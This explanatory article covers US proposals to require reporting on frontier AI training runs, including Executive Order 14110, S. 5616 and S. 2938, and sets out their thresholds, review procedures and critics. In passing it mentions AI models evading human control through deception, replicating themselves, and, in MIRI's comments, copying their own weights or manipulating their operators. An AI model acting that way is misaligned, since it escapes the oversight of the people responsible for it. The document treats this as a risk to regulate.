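# Bills in Congress to require reporting on frontier AI training

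## What is a duty to report AI training, and has the United States had one?

Since 2023, members of the United States Congress have proposed bills that would require developers of the most powerful AI models to report to a federal agency. Some of the bills would require notice of each large training run, the computing process that sets a model's parameters from data. Others would require the results of safety tests, the locations of large computing facilities, or only reports of serious accidents. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

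A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give an agency specified information at a specified time, with a penalty for failing to. It is less restrictive than a licence requirement, because a developer can proceed after filing its report, without waiting for permission. The bills would apply the duty to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The United States had something close to such a duty from January 2024 to January 2025, but one president had created it by executive order and the next ended it the same way.

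### Training runs and training compute

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training starts from weights that produce nonsense. The software feeds in an example, scores the output, adjusts the weights so that the next output scores slightly better, and repeats the process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, divides training into stages. In pre-training, the network goes through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the result with narrower datasets and rewards for good answers.

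Training produces a file of weights. Anyone who copies that file and has enough chips can run the model without the developer's consent, and without spending the money or months that training took. Governments that want to know about training therefore also tend to want to know who holds the weights and how securely.

The size of a training run is its training compute, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines as the total number of operations that training takes. An operation is one arithmetic step by a chip, usually abbreviated FLOP, for floating-point operation. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it performs per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would take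 about a year to perform 10^26 operations, the figure used in most of the American proposals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 operations.

Governments use this count because it gives a rough forecast of a model's abilities before the model exists. Researchers have found regular relations, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and the errors it makes on its training task, and models that make fewer errors have tended to be more capable in general. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and more compute has consistently led to better performance. A developer can also estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. A cloud company that rents out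 the chips can check the developer's figure without seeing how the model works. And because compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small firms.

Compute is a poor measure of danger, though. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as a less direct indicator of risk than a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists among the ways to get a comparable model while staying under a threshold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when someone uses the model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the example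 of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it uses repeated attempts or long reasoning when answering. A model trained with 10^24 operations would fall below nearly every threshold now in law or in draft.

Ansari nonetheless keeps the training threshold as a first screen, as Heim and Koessler did two years earlier. The harm from wrongly including a harmless model depends largely on what happens to developers above the threshold. If they only have to report, the developer files some paperwork, and the report itself can show the agency that the model is harmless. If models above the threshold were banned, the same mistake would keep a harmless product off the market. A reporting duty is therefore about the least harmful way to use such a crude measure when it wrongly includes a model, but a dangerous model below the threshold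 still goes unreported.

### The reporting scheme of Executive Order 14110

President Biden ordered this kind of reporting on 30 October 2023 in *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or had shown an intent to develop them. The order defined these as models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and were useful in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform at a high level, or be easily modified to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, automating cyberattacks or evading human control through deception. A model that met these conditions counted even if it was released to users with safeguards.

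Each company had to report to the government on an ongoing basis. It had to describe any current or planned training and the physical and digital protections around it. It had to state who owned and possessed the model's weights and how they protected them. It also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and explain what it had done to make the model safer. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence events, and the possibility of a model replicating itself.

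A company cannot know in advance whether its next model will be good at designing weapons, so a definition based on dangerous abilities does little to help it decide when to start reporting. The order therefore set numerical thresholds, which applied until the Secretary of Commerce set different ones. Companies had to report a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23, a thousand times fewer, if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order states no reason for the difference, but biological models are generally much smaller than language models, and a single threshold of 10^26 would probably have missed them.

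Under a second trigger, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, if the network between them carried over 100 gigabits per second, and if it had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Running at that maximum, a cluster would take just under twelve days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a training run. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, so in practice it would take some weeks. The hardware test therefore identified facilities that could complete a reportable training run in a short time, before anyone had announced one.

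The order also directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The companies would also have to make their foreign resellers verify customers' identities. Duties of this kind, on chip sellers or cloud providers, are called know-your-customer rules.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers and cluster owners. This 1950 statute lets the president collect information from industry for the national defence. On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that surveys defence-related industries, sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a standing rule requiring quarterly reports in the *Federal Register* (2024). President Trump revoked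 the order on 20 January 2025 through *Executive Order 14148* (2025), and the White House reported the revocation to the Speaker that March in *House Document 119-28* (2025).

The proposed rule is still the most detailed plan for federal reporting that the executive branch has published. Each quarter, a company would have had to email the bureau about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any qualifying cluster, that it planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects in the order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 more days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify anything still unclear. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The bureau expected the rule to apply to between zero and 15 companies and to take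 them about 5,000 hours a year in total.

| Trigger | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General model | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing cluster | 10^20 operations per second; network over 100 gigabits per second; one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second; network over 300 gigabits per second; no single-site condition |

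The rule also defined training, which the order had left vague, as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total computing power and developers repeat it many times on the same model. Their approach would be easier to administer, but it looks less safe now that so much of the improvement in models comes after pre-training.

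AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI laws and rules, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November 2024, two months before the order was revoked. The United States had therefore had a presidential instruction and one compulsory survey, but the quarterly scheme never took effect. It is hard to judge what the government learned from the survey because the Defense Production Act bars publication of the answers unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence.

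### What a statute adds

A president can cancel an executive order alone on the first day in office, but repealing a statute requires both houses of Congress to pass another one. This difference matters more for a reporting duty than it might elsewhere, because much of the reports' value comes from comparing them over years, and because companies will put little effort into a reporting system they expect to lapse at the next election.

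Congress can also write its own penalties. An executive order cannot create a new fine or crime, so an agency acting under one can use only the sanctions in the older statute the order rests on, and those may not suit AI developers. Executive orders also depend on existing funding. Biden's order told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing models only as far as available appropriations allowed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, also relies on existing appropriations, and that it is unclear how agencies will pay for some of the new work. A statute can set up an office and authorise funds for it, although Congress votes the money in separate spending laws and may provide less than the statute authorised.

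Executive Order 14409 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. An executive order can compel reports, as Biden's did, but this president chose not to require them. A statute would legally take that choice away from the White House, though a president who disliked the law could still understaff the office responsible for it or be slow to pursue a company that failed to file.

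### How a bill moves through Congress

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill. It then gets a number and goes to the committee or committees with authority over its subject. The committee may hold a hearing. If its leaders want to advance the bill, they schedule a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The leaders of that chamber decide whether it gets time on the floor. For the bill to become law, both chambers have to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

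A 2026 package shows how slow this can be even with support from both parties. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the two split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the draft cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The safety rules for frontier models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a combined bill that could get a floor vote in December.

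Senators can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely, and ending it takes 60 of the 100 votes, so a bill with only a bare majority usually fails in the Senate. Bills with broad support can clear this threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits and data centres, with amendments and a final vote still to come. Democrats won 56 seats in the next Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), so a reporting bill backed only by Democrats would be four votes short. If it did pass Congress, it would then go to a Republican president.

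Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end of it expires, however far it has advanced. A sponsor who wants to try again must introduce a new bill, which starts again in committee. The 118th Congress ended in January 2025. The 119th ends in January 2027, and any bills from 2025 and 2026 still pending then will expire.

Some of the best-known proposals never entered this process in the form that made the news. A framework describes what a law ought to do, often in a few pages, and contains no legal text for a committee to amend. A discussion draft, such as the Great American AI Act, has full legal language but is out for comment, and any of it can change before a bill is filed. Companies also write drafts, which have no legal standing unless a member of Congress introduces them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes one that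 the AI developer Anthropic shared privately with members. Members may also announce a bill well before filing it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists several that existed only as announcements in mid-September, including a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban "superintelligence". A framework can propose a threshold or a fine while leaving open details, such as which operations count towards the total, that an introduced bill has to settle or leave to an agency.

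## What would the 2024 Senate framework and the bill that followed have required?

Less than six months after Biden's order, four senators proposed a permanent law with some similar provisions. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. They published a two-page framework with a letter dated 16 April 2024 to the four senators then leading the Senate's work on AI. In December, Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, joined them in turning it into a bill. The framework would have required developers to notify the government before training a frontier model and obtain a licence before releasing it. The bill dropped the requirement to give notice before training and replaced the licence with a review that could end in a ban.

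### The framework of April 2024

The senators addressed only the "extreme risks" that AI would help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. They mentioned disinformation, fraud, bias and lost jobs but left those to other proposals. They cited testimony by Rick Stevens of Argonne National Laboratory, a federal research centre, that a small group working in secret with powerful enough AI tools could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. They conceded that a dedicated person could already find much of the relevant information online, but they worried about a single tool that gathers it all and gives it to a non-expert who types in simple questions.

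The framework would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's order, if they were also either broadly capable and general-purpose or intended by their developers for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. Senator Jack Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described these as models "still yet to be developed". If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is right, such a model now exists.

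The framework would have required companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power for AI to report large purchases or heavy use to an oversight body and to vet their customers, especially foreign ones. Developers would have had to notify the same body when developing a frontier model and before starting a training run. They would also have had to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect the model from theft. The framework left open whether they would have to report on those measures.

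A developer would have needed a licence before releasing a model. The licensing evaluation would have considered only whether the model had sufficient safeguards against the four risks. Licences would have come in tiers. A low-risk model might have qualified for open release, in which anyone can download the weights, while a riskier one might have been released only to vetted customers or to the public in some limited form.

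The senators did not choose an agency. They listed four candidates:

- a new body drawn from several agencies, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security;
- the Commerce Department, using NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security;
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and is used to handling classified information;
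- a new agency.

### The bill and its new office

Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) on 19 December 2024. It would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department within 180 days of becoming law. An under secretary with national security experience, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would have run the office.

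The office combined two of the framework's options. It would have been part of the Commerce Department, but eight other bodies, including the Energy Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would each have lent it at least one employee for at least a year. The under secretary could also have hired up to 50 people outside the usual civil service rules on appointment and pay, which would have helped the office compete with AI companies for staff. The bill authorised $50 million for the office without assigning the money to particular years.

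Most of the duties would have begun after the office was set up. The under secretary would have had a year from enactment to issue the standards for checking customers and for red-teaming, design the test for new models and write the rules for reviews. If the bill had become law on the day Romney introduced it, that work would have been due in December 2025.

### Which models the bill covered

A "covered frontier artificial intelligence model" had to meet three conditions together:

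- its training used more than 10^26 operations;
- it was "broadly capable, general-purpose, and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks", or its purpose was to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities;
- it was "accessible to users in the United States".

A specialised biology model that met the second condition fell under the bill only if it also passed 10^26 operations, because the sponsors did not copy the lower threshold that Biden's order set for biology models. Most such models would probably have fallen outside the bill, even though biological weapons were among the sponsors' main fears.

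The third condition was not in the framework, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of the bill, which defines neither "users" nor "accessible". If "users" means customers, the bill would not cover a model that a company trains and runs only for its own staff, and the company would not have to test the model, protect its weights or report anything about it. But no model is accessible to customers before its release, so on this reading the bill's pre-release review would not apply to any model.

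A court would probably try to avoid that result, and other parts of the text support a wider reading. The definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", when no finished model exists for anyone to use. The red-teaming standards also concern development and training. If "users" includes a developer's own employees in the United States, the bill would cover an internal model once those employees could use it, and the developer would have to secure the model and report on its security.

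Even then, the company would have to submit the model for review only if it sought to "deploy" the model, meaning release it, sell it or otherwise provide access to it "outside the custody of the developer". This included releasing an open model and presumably also selling access over the internet, although in the latter case the weights stay on the developer's machines. It did not include use by the developer's own staff, however capable the model was.

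That omission matters because the systems companies use internally differ from the ones they sell. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that frontier developers often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request. An internal research system may also be able to run code on company servers or change production systems, which an outside customer's chatbot cannot do. A company could have used such a system for months without starting the review.

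The sponsors of S. 5616 could have written it to cover internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points to another Senate bill of the same Congress, the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which defined a deployer as an entity that uses or operates a system "for internal use or for use by a third party". Similar wording in S. 5616 would have required a company to submit a model for evaluation before its own employees used it in their work.

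### Facilities, chips and cloud customers

A company might have first come under the law because it owned a data center. The bill defined a "covered data center" as a set of physically co-located machines with a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second, "including" machines linked at over 100 gigabits per second for training covered models. Biden's order had made that network speed a condition. The word "including" makes it look more like an example in the bill, so a site with slower links might also have counted.

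The bill would have required owners to report only the facility's location and their own name. Biden's order had also required reporting of the site's computing power, and it had applied to more than owners. Under the bill, an AI developer that rented a whole data centre would not have had to report anything about it. The office would have known from these reports where large facilities were, but not who was using them or for what purpose.

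Chip sellers and cloud providers came next. The bill covered sellers of chips and computers in four categories of the American export control list, and providers of what it called infrastructure as a service, meaning rented processing, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. When they dealt with foreign persons, these companies would have had to follow know-your-customer standards written by the under secretary. At a minimum, the standards had to cover:

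- the customer's name and, where applicable, internet address;
- the place from which the customer would use the product;
- beneficial ownership, meaning the people who ultimately own or control the customer;
- how long to keep this information and how to protect it;
- how to identify and report customers or transactions that could endanger national security.

The sellers would also have had to report to the office on how they were carrying out the standards, but they would not have had to report each sale. The text set no minimum purchase size, so a seller of a few listed chips would have had the same duty as a seller of thousands, unless the standards drew a distinction.

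A larger gap is in the bill's definition of a foreign person, which excluded any entity organised under American law and any person in the United States. A foreign company could therefore have bought chips through an American subsidiary without triggering the customer checks. The framework had proposed that sellers know all their large customers and take particular care with foreign ones.

### What developers would have reported

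Developers would have had to implement two sets of standards and report that they had done so. The first covered red-teaming and other techniques for reducing chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks during a model's development, including when choosing and processing its data. The under secretary would have written it with NIST, CISA and the Energy Department. CISA would have developed or identified the second set, which covered cybersecurity measures to protect model weights and other sensitive information. The office could have created ways to check that developers had put these measures in place.

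In these compliance reports, a developer would have had to describe how it had applied the standards, but not the size, date or purpose of a training run. The bill set no fixed filing dates, but it would have allowed the Secretary of Commerce to set a timetable by regulation.

The broad definition of a developer covered anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model. A small firm that downloaded an open model above the threshold and adapted it for its own use would seemingly have counted as a developer, and would have had to implement security standards meant to protect weights that anyone could already download. This may have been an oversight, because the sponsors said in the bill that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market.

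### The test, the notice and the 90-day review

Before deploying a covered model, a company would have had to run an evaluation and submit the results. Senator Maggie Hassan's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, called this a "take-home test". The government office created by the bill would have designed the evaluation and set the scoring criteria, but the company would have run it on its own.

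The test would have had to measure how far the model increased risk above a baseline, which the bill defined as what a person could do to bring about any of the five kinds of threat without help from a covered model. Repeating what a determined person could find in a library or get from a weaker model would therefore not have counted against the model. This is a sensible way to separate the danger of a new model from danger that already exists, but it is difficult to carry out, because the office would have had to estimate what people can do unaided in five fields where the most direct experiments would be unsafe or illegal. The test could also have covered the model's training data and weights, but the bill barred the under secretary from requiring tests for risks outside the five kinds.

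With the results, the company had to send a written notice that it wanted to deploy the model. The under secretary then had a choice. The office could start a review or do nothing. If it did start one, it had to:

- score the results against its standard rubric and decide whether the company had sufficiently reduced the five risks;
- check that the company had met the law's other requirements;
- finish within 90 days of accepting the notice, and tell the company the outcome within five more days.

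The office could have demanded more material from the company and asked the other agencies for help. The period would have started when the office accepted the notice, but the bill set no deadline for doing so, so a slow office could have extended the wait.

The text did not expressly stop a company from releasing its model during the review. It prohibited outright only the release of a model the under secretary had already banned, so a company could arguably have filed its results one day and released the model the next. A later ban might still have had some effect on a model the company ran on its own servers, since the company could switch off access, but no one could recall copies of weights that were already public. The office might have closed this gap through its regulations, but a waiting period seems important enough to belong in the statute.

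The summary from Hassan's office lists a "presumption of approval" among the bill's features, but the bill does not use those words and had only a weaker version. Review was optional, and if the office did nothing, the company could go ahead. The office could impose a ban only after making a specific finding, and had to announce it within five days of finishing its review. A true presumption would have required the office, and later a court, to favour release unless the evidence against it reached some stated level.

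### Bans, appeals and penalties

The under secretary could have prohibited deployment after finding that a model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The office would then have had to explain its decision to the company and include any technical feedback it thought appropriate.

The company could improve the model and request another review, which the office had to complete within 90 days and ahead of other work. A company that failed once and passed the second time might have waited 190 days, plus the time needed to fix the model. The company could also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to confirm or change the decision. The Department of Commerce would handle both the new review and the appeal, and the bill provided no special procedure for going to court.

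Any person who failed to comply with any part of the law or its regulations would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day, regardless of intent. This would have applied to a data-centre owner who did not report an address as well as to a developer who skipped the test. Only someone who knowingly deployed a model that the under secretary had banned could have gone to prison, for up to ten years. A developer who deployed a model without sending any notice would have risked the fines but not prison, because there would have been no ban to violate. The Attorney General could also have asked a federal court to enforce the law.

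The bill tied all of this power to a model's release. It included no requirement to report accidents and no express procedure for withdrawing a model that passed review but later proved dangerous.

### What the senators dropped from the framework

| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Hardware | Sellers and renters report large purchases or use and vet customers | Owners report large data centres; sellers and cloud providers check foreign customers |
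| Before training | Notice to the oversight body | No notice |
| Before release | Evaluation and a tiered licence | Company-run evaluation, notice, optional review, possible ban |
| Overseer | Four candidates | New office in the Commerce Department |
| Changes to the 10^26 threshold | Regular re-evaluation | Recommendations to Congress at least every two years |

The most important reporting requirement that S. 5616 dropped from the framework was notice before training. Biden's order had required companies to disclose planned training, and the framework would have kept a form of that requirement. Under S. 5616, the office could not be sure of learning about a particular model until the developer gave notice of deployment. By then the developer would have spent the money, and the weights would have existed, at risk of theft, for weeks or months. Senator Moran said that the sponsors had drawn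 on feedback from the tech industry, government and others, but they did not explain the change in their announcement. The bill's definition of a developer mentions starting a training run, which may be left over from a draft that still required the notice.

Because the bill replaced the licence, a model would have gone to market unless an official stopped it. This would have been far easier on companies and on a small office, which could have saved its effort for the models that looked worst. But an understaffed or unwilling office would have let every model through by default.

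The bill also dropped the framework's tiers. These were useful because a model may be reasonably safe when its developer can monitor how people use it, but quite unsafe as a free download. The framework could have allowed monitored access to such a model while refusing its release as a download. The bill gave the under secretary no explicit power to approve a release on conditions.

### How supporters and critics responded

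The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans, sent the most detailed comments on the framework. MIRI (2024) called it "an excellent first step" but objected that it focused only on misuse. A model could also cause harm by acting in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended, such as copying its own weights to another computer or manipulating its operators. Because this could happen during training or internal use, MIRI wanted evaluations throughout development as well as before release.

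The bill did little to meet this objection. It introduced red-teaming during development, but only for weapons and cyber risks, and it barred the office from requiring the pre-release test to cover anything else. The closest it came was a study of "unforeseen challenges and new risks", which the under secretary would have sent to Congress within three years and then every two years. The bill was narrower on this point than Biden's order, which required companies to report test results on a model's ability to replicate itself.

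MIRI also wanted the regulator to be able to change the compute threshold quickly. It cited research suggesting that the computing power needed for a given level of capability halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using an eighth of the computing power, and would have no obligations to the office. The senators left the decision to Congress. The Commerce Department would have sent it suggestions at least every two years, but Congress would not have had to adopt them.

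The bill would have given MIRI about half of what it wanted on outside audits. MIRI argued that AI companies should not assess their own work. Under the bill, companies would have tested their models alone, and a government office could have chosen to review the results. A company that tested its model half-heartedly could still have produced reassuring results. MIRI warned that researchers do not yet know how to tell whether a test has revealed everything a model can do.

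Nicholas Reese of New York University told PYMNTS in *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say* that Commerce and NIST were not set up as oversight agencies and would need new powers from Congress. S. 5616 would have given Commerce those powers. Reese called a new agency an "extreme step" that would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence services, and he preferred an existing Homeland Security office that deals with weapons of mass destruction. Jon Clay of the security company Trend Micro told PYMNTS that other countries were moving ahead with AI and that the United States should not hold itself back.

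IBM opposed the whole approach. In Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), its vice president Chris Padilla argued against licensing and regulatory oversight of AI models. He wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause, and he thought many outside developers examining an open model would find dangers better than one company checking its own product. Liability needs no new office or threshold, but it is poorly suited to the particular risks in the framework, because a lawsuit comes after the harm is done and no company could pay for the damage from a successful biological attack. IBM also had a commercial interest in open models, which a licensing system might have restricted.

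In *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, Americans for Prosperity made a more general case against licences, aimed at an earlier proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The group argued that compliance costs keep out new competitors and so protect existing companies. This objection has some force against the framework's licences but less against the bill, since a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can afford to run a test and write a notice. The bill would still have burdened small firms that fine-tune large models.

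Some advocates wanted more than the senators did. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their letter, set out a scheme requiring developers to get approval before both development and deployment, and concluded that such checks would fit the way companies already build frontier models. In June 2024 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with extreme risks, called for audits and licences for the most advanced systems. It was responding to a roadmap on AI legislation that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, a recipient of the April letter, had published in May. Roll Call reported that the roadmap and its associated material mentioned existential risk only once and left legislation to the ordinary committees.

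Groups that had been campaigning for such a law supported the bill. In *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024), the Center for AI Policy said it would buy "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". The group also praised the 90-day limit and a presumption of approval that the text did not contain. The claim about cost is plausible for a company that is approved quickly, but a delay of three to six months would be expensive in an industry that releases new models several times a year.

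Another advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, published a statement by MacKenzie, *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*. It presented the bill as a safeguard against both misuse and misalignment, the problem of models pursuing goals their developers did not intend. This is accurate for misuse, but the bill lacked the requirement to test for misalignment that MIRI had specifically requested.

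Few people outside these circles seem to have noticed the bill. Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2025), in *December 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup*, listed six entries under the bills introduced that month, and S. 5616 was not among them. The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that the bill had arrived too late to pass in that Congress and hoped the next Congress would use it as a blueprint. The American Institute of Physics bill tracker, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, records only the bill's introduction on 19 December.

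## How did Senators Hawley and Blumenthal move from licences to federal testing?

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made their first proposal before Romney's group did, and it was stricter. In September 2023 they proposed requiring companies to get a licence to develop the most advanced AI. Two years later they introduced S. 2938, which dropped the licence requirement and would instead make developers take part in an Energy Department testing program and give the department almost anything it asked for, including model weights.

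A licensing regime makes an activity illegal for anyone who lacks permission. Under American drug law, for example, a company cannot sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and the company has to supply the evidence. For AI, a government could require a licence to be in the business at all, to start a particular training run, or to release a finished model. Companies would then have to disclose information to get permission. A licensing agency can refuse an incomplete application, whereas an agency that runs a reporting scheme has to find and pursue the companies that don't report.

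A licensing requirement also keeps a model off the market while nobody knows whether it is safe, which protects the public if the model is dangerous but causes needless delay if it is harmless. Officials also need a standard for approving models. This is harder to set for AI than for most licensed products because researchers have no agreed test of whether a model is safe.

### The framework of September 2023

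Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on 8 September 2023, about seven weeks before Biden's order. At the time, Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology, and Hawley was its senior Republican. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal called the framework the "first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections and hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

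The text, archived by AGORA as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would have had to register information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting adverse incidents.

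GPT-4 was already on sale, but seven months later Romney's group still described models above 10^26 operations as a future development. Hawley and Blumenthal therefore seem to have had a much lower threshold in mind in 2023 than the one in their 2025 bill.

The oversight body could have audited companies that applied for licences, and might have shared its enforcement powers with state attorneys general. It would also have reported on AI's economic effects, including on jobs. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, because employees who expect to work for the industry next may regulate it less strictly.

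The framework would have required developers to tell users and business customers about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers access to the data needed to evaluate the model. The oversight body would have run a public database that included significant accidents. The framework also covered lawsuits against AI companies, exports to hostile countries, and protections for consumers and children.

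The framework did not say whether a licence would cover a company or each of its models, or whether it would be needed before training or only before release. It gave examples of the models it covered but did not define them. Supporters noticed these gaps, and the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* argued that a bill would need specific criteria for the high-risk systems that required a licence, and that the oversight body should adjust them over time. The director of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, had raised the idea of licensing AI software before a House committee that June, and CSET also wanted the key elements defined first.

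### Which systems and developers S. 2938 covers

The two senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S. 2938, on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) noted that the White House was by then warning that regulation could hold back innovation and help China. Amid those warnings, a testing program was probably easier to defend than a licence, although neither senator explained the change in his launch statement.

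The bill's only criterion for an "advanced artificial intelligence system" is that it was trained with more than 10^26 operations. S. 5616 had also required that a model be general-purpose or meant for a dangerous field, and that it be accessible to American users. Hawley and Blumenthal dropped those conditions, which avoided the uncertainty over whether a model used only by its developer's staff has "users".

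The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* presents this as a way to keep the threshold current as algorithms improve. The process would be slow, since a joint resolution has to clear the same steps as a bill. Congress could also change the number through those steps without waiting for the Secretary.

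A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" an advanced system meant for interstate or foreign commerce, or who takes steps to start a training run. S. 5616 had covered anyone who fine-tuned a model. The later bill would exclude people who make small changes, but it sets no threshold for what counts as substantial.

### Participation, materials and the ban on deployment

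Every covered developer would have to "participate in the program" and provide the Secretary, on request, with whatever the program needed. The bill gives these examples:

- the system's underlying code;
- the data used to train it;
- its weights;
- its "interface engine or other implementation";
- detailed information about its training, architecture and other aspects.

The bill does not define "interface engine", which is not a common term. The drafters may have meant "inference engine", the software that runs a trained model. The wording makes little practical difference because the Secretary could also request other necessary materials.

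Josh Hawley's Senate office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025) that developers would have to submit product information before deploying a system. The text of the bill, S. 2938, is looser, with no filing date and no express duty to tell the department that a model exists. A developer would have to answer questions, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. The 2023 framework had dealt with this through registration, which S. 2938 lacks.

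No one could deploy an advanced system without complying with these duties. The bill, much like S. 5616, counts open-source release as deployment but not use by the developer's own staff. Because the ban is not limited to new models, a company already selling access to one above the threshold would apparently have to comply or withdraw it.
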